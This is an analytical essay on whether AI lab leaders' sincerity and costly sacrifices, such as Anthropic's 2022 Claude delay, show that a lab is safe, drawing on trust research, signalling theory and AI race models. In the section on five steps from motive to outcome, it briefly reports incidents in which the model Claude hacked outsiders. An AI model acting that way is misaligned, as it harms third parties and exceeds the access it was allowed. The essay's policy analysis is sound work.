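# What sincere motives do and do not show about an AI lab's safety

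## The claim that a lab's leaders care, and the steps from motive to safety

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Although they sell this technology, their leaders have warned for years that it could do enormous harm and might even kill everyone. Anthropic's leaders go further and present the whole company as a response to that danger. When critics doubt their sincerity, they point to decisions that cost the company money, reasoning that insincere people wouldn't have made them. Outsiders see little of what happens inside a lab, so they may be tempted to infer the rest from the leaders' motives.

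### Sincere warning or sales pitch

Many commentators do not take the warnings at face value. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who talk of extinction are really telling investors how important their own work is, and that the talk draws attention away from damage AI already does. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and noted that executives had recently switched from warning about the end of civilisation to warning about the end of office jobs. The linguist Emily Bender, interviewed for a BBC story that reappears in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), sees the warnings as another case of companies claiming powers they have not demonstrated.

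Alexander (2026) gives the fullest reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He rejects three versions of the charge: that the warnings are hype, that they distract from present harms, and that they pave the way for rules that would leave the field to a few well-connected firms. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 10% or more. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was debating the danger in October 2013, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed and he did not work in tech. People have also risked or given up money for their beliefs. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, which could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions.

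The survey makes it unlikely that companies invented the worry, but it isn't evidence about any particular executive. The resignations are good evidence about the people who resigned, but the question is about the people who stayed. The 2013 debate is direct evidence about Amodei, who had no AI company to advertise at the time.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, made a similar point to a Canadian parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca). He called the idea that the extinction warnings are a corporate stunt "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades, but said chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to make the product sound better.

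The points above do not answer a more careful version of the marketing charge. Coxon had written that the fear inside the labs "is not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that a warning can be both sincerely believed and an advertisement, and that it helps sales whether or not the speaker intends it to. That seems right, but it is a claim about the warnings' effect, so it gives no reason to think that the people who issue them are lying.

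Suppose the reply is right, and Anthropic's leaders hold the fear they profess and have given up real money because of it. Sincerity here means having the concern and being willing to give up money for it, which does not imply being right. What would their sincerity show about whether the company is safe, or whether it makes everyone else safer?

### What Anthropic says it is doing

The leaders fear two main kinds of harm. One is misuse, in which a person uses an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. The public worries about both. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% said they were concerned about a threat to human survival, but Americans worried much more about people using AI to hurt other people. The two harms call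 for different precautions, because a filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not help with a model that has learned the wrong goals.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out Anthropic's theory of change, meaning how its actions should bring about the result it wants. Anthropic builds powerful models at the frontier, and builds them carefully. It publishes its safety techniques so other companies can adopt them. Its responsible practices attract talented people, and rivals who want those people have to match the practices. Its published risk analyses help the public and governments oversee the industry. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and stresses that it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He claims that total risk across all companies ends up lower than if Anthropic did not exist.

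When a candidate accepts a job because of some practice X, Amodei asks that person to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He likens the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. The comparison is apt because the rivals only need to want the recruits, even if they don't care about safety at all.

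An earlier statement of Anthropic's views relied more on the need for research. The company argued that large models behave differently from small ones, so people who want to make dangerous systems safe must work on systems near the frontier. Too much caution, in its view, would leave the most safety-minded researchers studying models that no longer matter. This argument requires less than the Race to the Top, since a company can study frontier models without leading the industry, as long as it is near the front. Amodei thinks a company is best able to pull the industry upward when it leads, though it can still have a weaker effect from further back.

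Both versions have the same drawback, and the company has acknowledged it from the start. Anthropic wrote of a "difficult trade-off", since research done for safety can speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. Amodei now says that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He believes the track record nonetheless validates the strategy, and adds that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

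Giving up revenue is good evidence that the leaders will give up money for what they believe, but showing that their strategy works would require evidence about other companies and the overall level of risk. The story about recruits is the right type of evidence, though it comes from the person with the largest stake in it, and a rival can be interested in a practice without adopting it.

### Five steps from motive to outcome

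There are at least five steps between a leader's good motive and a safer world, and any of them can fail even when the earlier ones succeed.

1. The leader cares about the danger. This fails if an executive talks about extinction mainly to attract investment, as Seymour suspects.
2. The leader judges the risk correctly. This fails if an executive who truly fears losing control of AI believes that current training methods will prevent it, and they won't.
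3. The strategy, carried out as intended, would lower the risk. This fails if a company that goes to the frontier to study dangerous models brings forward the day when everyone has them.
4. The organisation carries the strategy out. Anthropic fell short in a small way when it told Congress that incidents in which its model Claude hacked outsiders were best put down to misconfiguration, and later had to walk the letter back.
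5. Rivals' reactions do not cancel the gain. Anthropic held its Mythos model back for four months, as Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported; a rival that used such a delay to catch up, and skimped on testing to do it, would undo some of the good.

The letter to Congress is one of the complaints on a list by Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinise AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the exchange that followed. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter and two other items better. He said that in much of the rest, Calvin was objecting to consequences of a strategy the company had held for years. This describes the disagreement quite accurately, and it moves the argument from the first step to the third. A list of sacrifices made in pursuit of the strategy will not satisfy a critic who thinks the strategy is bad.

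Judging the risk deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the right strategy depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic's earlier statement described three kinds of possible world. In optimistic ones, catastrophic failures are unlikely whatever the company does. In intermediate ones, safety takes hard work, and the company's research might be what makes the difference. In pessimistic ones, no technique can make advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's job is to prove this and help prevent anyone from building it. A leader with the same concern for humanity should therefore keep building in an optimistic world and try to halt the field in a pessimistic one. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that the company would stop if it came to think otherwise. Even if he is sincere, he might not notice if that belief were wrong. Anthropic raised a similar worry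 when it said that its expectation of rapid progress might be "biased by our work on AI development".

The founders' work before Anthropic illustrates the strategy step. By Anthropic's account, several of them worked out the scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably with size, and the founding team led the effort to train GPT-3, an early large language model, at OpenAI. Amodei led safety work at OpenAI in 2017. It is hard to argue that GPT-3 slowed the field down. Perhaps the knowledge gained justified training it, or someone else would have trained a similar model soon afterwards. The founders' concern for safety does not help to settle either argument, because both are about consequences.

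Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is then about 33%. Proof of the first step, that the leader cares, raises it to 41%. For a cynic who began with only a 20% chance that the leader cares, the same proof raises it from 8% to 41%. Decisions that involve sacrifice can therefore be important evidence, and a cynic should change their mind a good deal. But once the leader's caring is proven, cynic and believer are both at 41%, and further sacrifices can't raise that figure by showing again that the leader cares.

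### Good will, competence and principle

Researchers who study trust at work have faced the same problem. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects them to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. They name three qualities that make a party worth trusting. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any selfish profit motive. Ability is the set of skills that lets a party have influence in a specific domain. Integrity is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

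They write that each of these "may vary independently of the others". Their example is a mentor who means well but lacks ability. Such a mentor may not know who in the company should hear about what, and so can harm the career of the person they are trying to help. Ability is also specific to its domain: an employer may rely on an analyst for calculations but keep the same analyst away from an important customer. This matters for frontier labs because the skill they display most often is making models more capable, which is different from keeping those models under control.

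A decision that hurts the company is strongest as evidence of benevolence. It is also some evidence of integrity if the company had promised beforehand to act that way, but it is very little evidence of ability. Anthropic's four-month delay shows that the company would accept a delay of that length, not that its staff spent the time fixing the right problems. Benevolence does not guarantee integrity either. A leader can drop a promise for entirely public-spirited reasons, and outsiders can then no longer rely on it. Calvin's complaints included the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules on the safeguards its models need. That version dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

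People who rate someone highly on one of these qualities tend to rate them highly on the others. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (2007), Colquitt, Scott and LePine pooled 132 independent samples and found that ability, benevolence and integrity each had its own link to trust, with ability's the strongest. But ratings of the three also correlated strongly with one another, at between .62 and .68. The qualities may really go together in most workplaces, or a good impression of one may spill over to the others. The correlations don't show which explanation is right, so anyone who has just decided that a chief executive is sincere should be wary of letting that impression raise their opinion of the executive's other qualities.

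Opinion surveys can conflate a lab's motives with its ability to control what it builds. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and separately whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. It scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, and averaged the two answers with a general question about trust in companies. A respondent who thinks the labs mean well but cannot control what they build averages 4 on the first two questions, the same as someone who is unsure about both. This may not matter for a study of general attitudes, but the average obscures a view that a reader of Anthropic's warnings might reasonably reach.

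The introduction to *I Think You Are Trustworthy, Need I Say More?* explains that researchers still contest the structure of the 1995 model, and that some prefer to divide trust into two kinds, one based on reasoning and one on feeling. Mayer and colleagues also had in mind two specific parties in a workplace. A lab has thousands of employees, so its founders may have the good will while the competence, or the lack of it, is somebody else's. The lab's own qualities also don't show what its rivals will do.

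A lab can behave well without good will. Mayer and colleagues point out that people can cooperate without trust when outside controls would punish deceit, or when the other side's interests happen to match their own. A lab with cynical leaders and strict inspection might be less dangerous than one with sincere leaders and no inspection. The best reason to care about motive is that inspection of frontier labs is still limited, and where nobody can check a lab's conduct, its safety depends heavily on what the people inside want.

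### Three meanings of "a safe lab"

People who argue about whether Anthropic is a safe lab are often answering different questions. One is whether Anthropic is safer than its rivals. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing critic of the labs, thinks Anthropic's leaders use this comparison as their main excuse. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he describes their position as a belief that they cannot stop AI development but can "race more safely than the competition". Although he is unsure whether this makes it moral to build the technology, he is certain that anyone who builds it for this reason takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

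Another question is whether the danger from this company is low enough to accept, regardless of how it compares with other labs. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include Soares, declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories could stand by that even if every other lab turned out to be worse. Mowshowitz holds both views at once, writing that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Krueger told Canadian legislators that the fear of extinction was no stunt and, without contradiction, also signed the statement.

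Amodei himself makes a different claim, that the world is safer because Anthropic exists. Whether that is true depends on more than whether the lab is safe, or safer than its rivals, as a made-up case shows. Suppose that without a careful lab, a single rival builds the decisive AI system, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. Now add a careful lab that has an even chance of getting there first and would run a 4% risk. If the rival copies some of the careful lab's practices and lowers its own risk to 8%, the overall risk falls to 6%. If the rival instead cuts corners to keep up and its risk climbs to 20%, the overall risk rises to 12%. In both cases the careful lab's own risk is 4%, which is lower than its rival's but not safe by any ordinary standard. To know which case is closer to the truth, one would have to know how the rival responds to a careful competitor.

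## Signalling theory: what a costly act can prove

The economist Michael Spence, writing about job applicants, developed a precise version of the argument that insincere people wouldn't have given up the money. His theory explains when an expensive act reveals something about the person who does it, and why the same act may reveal nothing about that person's other qualities.

### Spence's job market

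An employer can't see how productive applicants are before hiring them, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be productive. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when education could show employers which applicants were more productive, even if it taught nothing useful.

In his example, members of Group I are worth 1 to the employer and members of Group II are worth 2. Anyone can acquire an amount of education, y, at a cost of y for members of Group I and y/2 for members of Group II, counting time and mental strain as well as fees. The employer believes that anyone with at least y* education belongs to Group II, and pays those people 2 and everybody else 1. Since pay rises only at y*, applicants get either exactly that much education or none.

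An applicant who doesn't bother earns 1. An applicant who gets the education is left with 2 − y* in Group I, or 2 − y*/2 in Group II. The groups separate when studying is a bad deal for Group I and a good deal for Group II:

2 − y* < 1 < 2 − y*/2, which simplifies to 1 < y* < 2.

If y* is 1.5, a member of Group I would keep only 0.5 after studying and so does not study, while a member of Group II keeps 1.25 and does. The employer's belief is then correct, even though studying made nobody more productive. Education would no longer tell the groups apart if y* were below 1, because both would study, or above 2, because neither would.

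So an expensive act is informative only if it is a worse bargain for one type than for the other. Spence adds in a footnote that a signal's cost can correlate with one kind of ability and not with another, so education might be a signal for some jobs and useless for others. This matters a great deal for AI labs, because people want to know about several qualities at once.

### The condition for a lab

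When two labs delay the same product, they lose the same revenue whatever their motives. They differ in what they get for it. Let C be the money a lab gives up and B the value of looking trustworthy, for example in recruiting. Let V be what a sincere lab would pay for the safety it expects to gain. An insincere lab doesn't care about that safety, so the sacrifice separates the two when

B < C < B + V.

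Suppose B is $300 million and V is $400 million. A sacrifice of $500 million then separates the labs, because only a sincere lab would make it. An insincere lab would sacrifice $200 million for the reputation alone, and $800 million is too expensive even for a sincere lab. In practice outsiders have to guess at B, which may include benefits the company hasn't disclosed.

Public warnings do badly on this test, because C is small and may even be negative. If they help to sell the product, as Serazio argues, an insincere company would issue them too. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that statements of ethical commitment also cannot signal good intent on their own, and carry information only if the companies making them reliably behave better. She also describes a dilemma for companies that want to prove their good intent, since a company can send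 a low-cost signal without changing its behaviour, but a costly one might leave it unable to compete.

A sincere lab may have no way to prove its sincerity without giving up more than it would gain. In an example from Spence, applicants can buy education only in amounts of 1 or 3. An amount of 1 is too little to deter the less productive applicants, and 3 costs the more productive ones more than the raise is worth. Labs also have only a few options to choose from. They can sometimes restrict who gets access to a model, but they can't adjust a release to the exact degree that would prove a point. So a lab that has never made a dramatic sacrifice isn't necessarily cynical.

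Spence also found stable situations in which everyone gets the education, so employers learn nothing from it. Employers expect it and applicants without it look bad, so both groups of applicants get it. The same could happen with safety practices. If every frontier lab published risk analyses because recruits and customers expected them, publishing one would reveal nothing about a lab's motives, though the analyses might still make the industry safer. So the more Anthropic's Race to the Top succeeds in getting other labs to adopt its practices, the less those practices distinguish Anthropic from companies that only want the recruits.

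Employers in Spence's model see how their hires perform and abandon beliefs about education that turn out to be false. People watching AI labs lack this feedback, because there are only a few frontier labs, nobody gets a full view of their leaders' motives, and the feared catastrophe hasn't happened. A mistaken belief about which sacrifices indicate sincerity could go uncorrected for years.

### Four ways of paying

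CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied signalling theory to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. The report described four mechanisms, which differ mainly in when the sender pays and whether the sender can get the money back.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | An example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On breaking a public commitment | Promising publicly to test models |
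| Sunk costs | At the start | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | Verifying AI systems over a long period |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to offset the cost later | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down. This definition fits tying hands well but sunk costs less well, because a company that has built a testing facility has spent the money whether or not it later backs down.

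The mechanisms also differ in how well they would expose an insincere lab. Tying hands works only if somebody will punish a broken promise, because a cynical company that expects no punishment can promise whatever it likes. A sunk cost is harder to fake but doesn't bind the company afterwards. Installment costs are probably the most useful for an outsider judging a company's current motives, because the company has to keep paying. Reducible costs are the weakest if the company was always likely to get its money back. For instance, research on interpreting models might lead to better products, so a company with no interest in safety could have funded it too.

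### Holding back Claude in 2022

CSET's main example of a company sending a costly signal was Anthropic. In the summer of 2022, the company finished training the first version of its model Claude but didn't release it, citing a need for more safety testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude came out the following March.

Amodei described the decision on a podcast in February 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he said the company had worried about setting off an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. He called the choice "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had lost the lead in consumer AI because of it.

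CSET classed the forgone revenue as an installment cost and concluded that the delay made Anthropic's commitments to safety more credible. In CSET's view, waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. CSET contrasted this with OpenAI's "system card" for GPT-4, which described the model's risks and the tests OpenAI had run. Researchers liked the card, but CSET thought the earlier release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it as a signal, because that release led competitors to speed up or get around their own safety reviews. Google, for example, set up a "green lane" to release products faster. The comparison was unfavourable to OpenAI even though Helen Toner, one of the co-authors, sat on its board at the time.

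CSET wrote that Anthropic delayed to promote industry norms, and not to recoup its losses through a larger market share later. The delay alone can't support that claim. It shows that the company accepted a loss, but not why, and CSET's explanation is close to the one Anthropic would give. CSET was more careful about risk, and did not claim that the delay had made a catastrophe less likely or that Anthropic's plan of building frontier models was a good one. Amodei did make a claim about the outcome, saying that "probably the world gained a few months".

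The cost of the delay is also less certain than it looks. The inference depends on the cost that Anthropic's leaders expected when they made the decision, and in the summer of 2022 hardly anyone knew how popular a chatbot would be. OpenAI itself intended ChatGPT as a fairly low-key "research preview". If Anthropic's leaders expected a modest product launch, they knowingly gave up a modest amount, and the loss of the consumer market was partly bad luck. But they may have foreseen more than OpenAI did. A fear of starting an arms race suggests that they expected the model to attract a lot of attention, which would make the delay a stronger signal.

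### From sincerity to strategy

How much should a sacrifice like this change our estimate of whether a lab's strategy is sound? A strategy is sound here if it would lower the overall risk when carried out as intended. Suppose half of all labs are sincere, and that a sincere lab makes the sacrifice with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.1. Suppose also that 40% of sincere labs have a sound strategy, as do 20% of insincere ones, perhaps because careful work happens to suit their business.

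Among 1,000 such labs, 300 of the 500 sincere ones make the sacrifice, and 50 of the 500 insincere ones do. So 300 of the 350 labs that make it are sincere, or about 86%, compared with 50% of all the labs. Of those 350, 120 sincere labs and 10 insincere ones have a sound strategy, or about 37%, compared with 30% of all the labs.

The same result comes from a short formula. Where s is the probability that the lab is sincere,

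probability of a sound strategy = 0.2 + 0.2 × s.

Each extra percentage point of confidence that the motive is sincere adds only a fifth of a point of confidence that the strategy is sound. A second sacrifice of the same kind, if independent of the first given the lab's motive, raises the probability of sincerity to about 97% and that of a sound strategy to 39.5%. Certainty that the motive is sincere would raise the probability of a sound strategy only to 40%. If a lab declines to make the sacrifice, the probability of sincerity falls to 31% and that of a sound strategy to 26%.

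These figures are invented, and a defender of Anthropic could reasonably dispute the 40% and the 20%. Someone who thinks good motives matter enormously might put them at 80% and 10%, and the same sacrifice would then raise the probability of a sound strategy from 45% to 70%. So the disagreement is about how much better sincere people are at choosing strategies, and no number of sacrifices can settle that. Sincere people could even be worse at it, if leaders who are frightened of a rival winning tend to rush.

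### When the act bears on the strategy directly

The calculation assumes, often wrongly, that once the motive is known, the act gives no further information about whether the strategy is sound. If A is the sacrifice, S is sincerity and G is a sound strategy, the assumption is that P(G | S, A) = P(G | S), and likewise for insincere labs.

One reason is that some sacrifices take good judgement to choose. A lab might spend heavily on a precaution that only people who understand the danger well would think of. With the other numbers unchanged, suppose sincere labs make the sacrifice 90% of the time if their strategy is sound and 40% if it is unsound. Sincere labs still make it 60% of the time overall, so the probability of sincerity is again 86%. But the labs that make the sacrifice now include 190 with a sound strategy, 180 of them sincere and 10 insincere, so the probability of a sound strategy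 rises to 54%, above the earlier 40% ceiling.

A sacrifice can also lower the share of labs with a sound strategy. If sincere labs with a sound strategy make the sacrifice 30% of the time and those with an unsound one 80% of the time, the average is again 60%, but only 70 of the 350 labs have a sound strategy. That is 20%, down from 30%. A sacrifice made to guard against the wrong danger would be of this type. The Claude delay might look a little like one on Anthropic's own theory, since Amodei thinks a careful company is best able to raise its rivals' standards when it leads, and he says the delay gave away the lead in consumer AI. He could answer that setting off an arms race would have done more harm than the lead could have made up for. The size of the loss fits either view, so choosing between them requires examining the strategy itself.

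An act can also lower risk directly, whatever the motive behind it. If holding Claude back postponed the rush to release chatbots, everybody gained those months, and would have gained them even if Anthropic had only been worried about bad reviews. Crediting the delay on these grounds requires evidence of its effects, such as whether labs did useful safety work in the extra time. Amodei offered no such evidence in the remarks Tech Newsday reported. CSET's account of Google suggests that the rush began soon after another company released a chatbot. If so, the delay changed when the race started but not how companies ran it.

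### What the lab paid for, how much and when

A costly act shows that a lab cared about a particular goal at the time, roughly as much as it cared about what it gave up for it. People tend to infer more than this.

By Amodei's account, Anthropic held Claude back to avoid starting an arms race. The delay is good evidence that its leaders worried about arms races and hasty releases. It is weaker evidence about how they would treat a model that had learned the wrong goals. It is no evidence that they were reluctant to train powerful models, because they had just trained one. Rosenstock also suggests that AI workers, competitors, consumers and regulators might each interpret the same act differently. A delay that impresses a regulator could make a customer think the product is unfinished. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments,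 so an official might misjudge how much a company believed it was giving up.

A lab that gives up $500 million has shown that the safety and the reputation together were worth at least that much to it, but not that it would give up $50 billion. The stakes have grown a great deal since the Claude delay. Anthropic announced $580 million in funding in April 2022, and by October 2026, as Serazio notes, both it and OpenAI were considering trillion-dollar stock market listings. But a young company that risks its place in a new market may be giving up a larger share of its prospects than a rich company that gives up far more money.

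Timing matters because motives can change, whereas the productivity of Spence's applicants stays the same. It also matters because Anthropic's restraint was conditional. Amodei said that once someone else had released a chatbot, Anthropic concluded that the arms race had started and that it could release its own. The delay shows that the company would hold back while it was ahead and no rival had released a chatbot. It is much weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would hold back after a rival's release, which is the situation labs have mostly been in since then. Anthropic's decisions in 2026, with far more money at stake, are better evidence about the company today.

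Questioning what a signal shows doesn't require accusing the sender of bad faith, because a sender can mean well and still leave people with a false impression. Rosenstock warns against treating signals as purely strategic, since anyone who questions what a signal means then seems to be calling the sender a liar.

### Warnings from before the companies existed

Some evidence about motive doesn't depend on cost. Spence distinguished signals, which people can choose to change, from indices, which they can't. A service record is an index because nobody can alter what they did. Old statements about AI are indices too, because an executive who didn't express worry about extinction in 2013 can't go back and do so.

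Alexander relies on this kind of evidence when he argues that AI leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies. His best example is Amodei. Besides the 2013 debate, he cites a 2017 interview in which Amodei, then at OpenAI, said he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. Amodei also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as a policy and ethics adviser. Hedley gave executives a presentation about building a coalition of labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

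Other leaders' early statements help test the argument. *The Doomsday Warnings AI CEOs Gave When They First Founded Their Companies* (Wright, 2026) collects several. Elon Musk compared AI development to "summoning the demon" in 2014, about a year before helping to found OpenAI and nine years before founding xAI. Sam Altman said in June 2015 that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He co-founded OpenAI about six months later and was already running the start-up investor Y Combinator, so his remark is poor evidence of a fear independent of business interests. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, took the opposite view in 2015 and called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. His example helps Alexander's case because it shows that not everyone in the industry was voicing alarm at the time.

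Amodei's warnings have grown stronger over time, so "the exact same warnings" overstates their consistency. In the spring of 2022, more than a year after leaving OpenAI to found Anthropic, he said AI "could be some kind of threat to humanity" and described the long-term argument for this as "at least potentially legitimate". He later put the chance of things going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at between 10% and 25%. The change could reflect a growing product to promote, but the models also became far more capable over those years, which would alarm a sincere person too. The mild wording in 2022 is harder to explain cynically, since a new company marketing itself on safety had every reason to give strong warnings.

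Alexander's argument answers the charge that these leaders made up the danger to sell their products, at least in the cases of Amodei and Musk. It shows less about what they would give up for their beliefs, because someone with no AI company gives up very little by warning about AI. The early statements are evidence that they believed in the danger, and the later sacrifices are evidence that they were willing to give something up for that belief. Sincerity requires both, so the two kinds of evidence support each other.

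Early fear of AI isn't a sign of pure motives, either. Someone who believes AI could end the world also believes it may be the most important technology ever built, which is a reason to want to be the person building it. People who shared the fear also didn't stick to one strategy. In 2017 Amodei's answer to the arms race was to get the existing organisations to cooperate, but a few years later he started a new one that competes with them. Musk and Altman had also warned early, and both ended up running rival labs. Because all three leaders gave early warnings, those warnings can't show that one of their companies is safer than another.

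## Race models: why developers who fear disaster still speed up

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of how leaders who share a fear of AI can still push each other to go faster. The models describe a race in which each developer gains by finishing first, so spending time on safety puts a developer at a disadvantage. They leave out a great deal, and most of their numbers are assumptions. But they let researchers change a lab's motives in the model, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the danger falls.

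### A race among teams that all dislike disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winning team's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

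A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad the team thinks a rival's success would be compared with a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the top team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the top team chooses safety s, the runner-up can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. It will leave the top team alone as long as

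s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The top team wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

When the leading team is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.25, the winner's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If enmity rises to 1, the winner's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The teams' capabilities are the same in both cases, and every team wants to avoid disaster. Even in the second case, the winner is as careful as it can be without being overtaken by the runner-up, whose system would be even less safe.

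When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each must weigh the fact that taking more risk improves its chance of winning but makes disaster more likely if it wins. The more a team dreads a rival's victory, which the model calls enmity, the more risk it accepts. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose total safety, but at an enmity of 1 they choose a safety level of only 0.5. Adding a third team at that enmity lowers the safety level to 0.33.

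### Fear of disaster and fear of a rival

Whether sincerity helps in this model depends on what the sincere person fears. Enmity is the loss from a rival succeeding in one's place divided by the loss from a disaster. Suppose the leaders of every team value their own success at 100, a rival's at 60 and a disaster at 0. Enmity is then 40/100, or 0.4, and a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.5. If they come to dread disaster more and value it at −100, enmity falls to 40/200, or 0.2, and the same lead gives a safety level of 1, which is total safety.

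But suppose they also decide that a rival would use AI to dominate everyone else, and value the rival's success at −60. Enmity rises to 160/200, or 0.8, and the winner's safety drops to 0.25. They now run a greater risk of disaster than they did at the start, even though they fear it more.

Leaders of AI companies have expressed both fears. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried about losing control of AI systems, but also that not building them might leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Altman has made a similar argument about democracies developing AI first. Someone with these views might have low enmity towards Google and very high enmity towards a Chinese lab, but a model with one level of enmity for everybody can't represent that difference.

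If the teams' enmities differ, the same calculation limits the winner's safety to its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity. The winner's own enmity doesn't affect this limit. So a rival that strongly opposes a careful lab winning can push that lab into taking risks. A careful lab in second place can do the same to the leader, which should worry anyone who joins the race out of concern for safety.

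Armstrong and colleagues' model excludes careless rivals, because every team chooses its safety level by the same reasoning. But the excuse that Soares attributes to Anthropic's leaders depends on rivals being more careless than they are. A lab with no enmity would still rather win with a safety level of 0.4 than lose to a rival whose level is 0.3. It would therefore have a defensible reason to go ahead despite a 60% chance of disaster. It would also go ahead if the rival's level were really 0.8 and the lab had mistaken it for 0.3.

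### The prize and the danger each lab ignores

Labs can end up in a dangerous race without being hostile to one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that care only about their own commercial stakes. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a large commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

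Going slower gives safety research more time to work. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, before a lab will accept it. If one rule set the same research share for every lab, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough, because the only cost would be receiving the profits a month later. Three racing labs each require

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%.

The first term is three times as high as under a common rule because a catastrophe would destroy three labs' stakes and each lab counts only its own. The 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize, because a lab that delays alone improves its rivals' chances, while a delay that applies to every lab leaves the odds unchanged.

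| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the risk that comes from the contest depends on the order in which the two causes are removed. In the table, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger its own research adds, risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes only 39% of the original gap. The two causes multiply each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the blame. Gan's average of the two figures is 65%.

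The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model. Gan took both, along with the number of companies, from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and that the prize makes up half of the industry's value at the end, then set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to spend that share of their computing power. The model therefore shows how strong the commercial incentive would have to be for labs to race this fast, but not whether real labs do.

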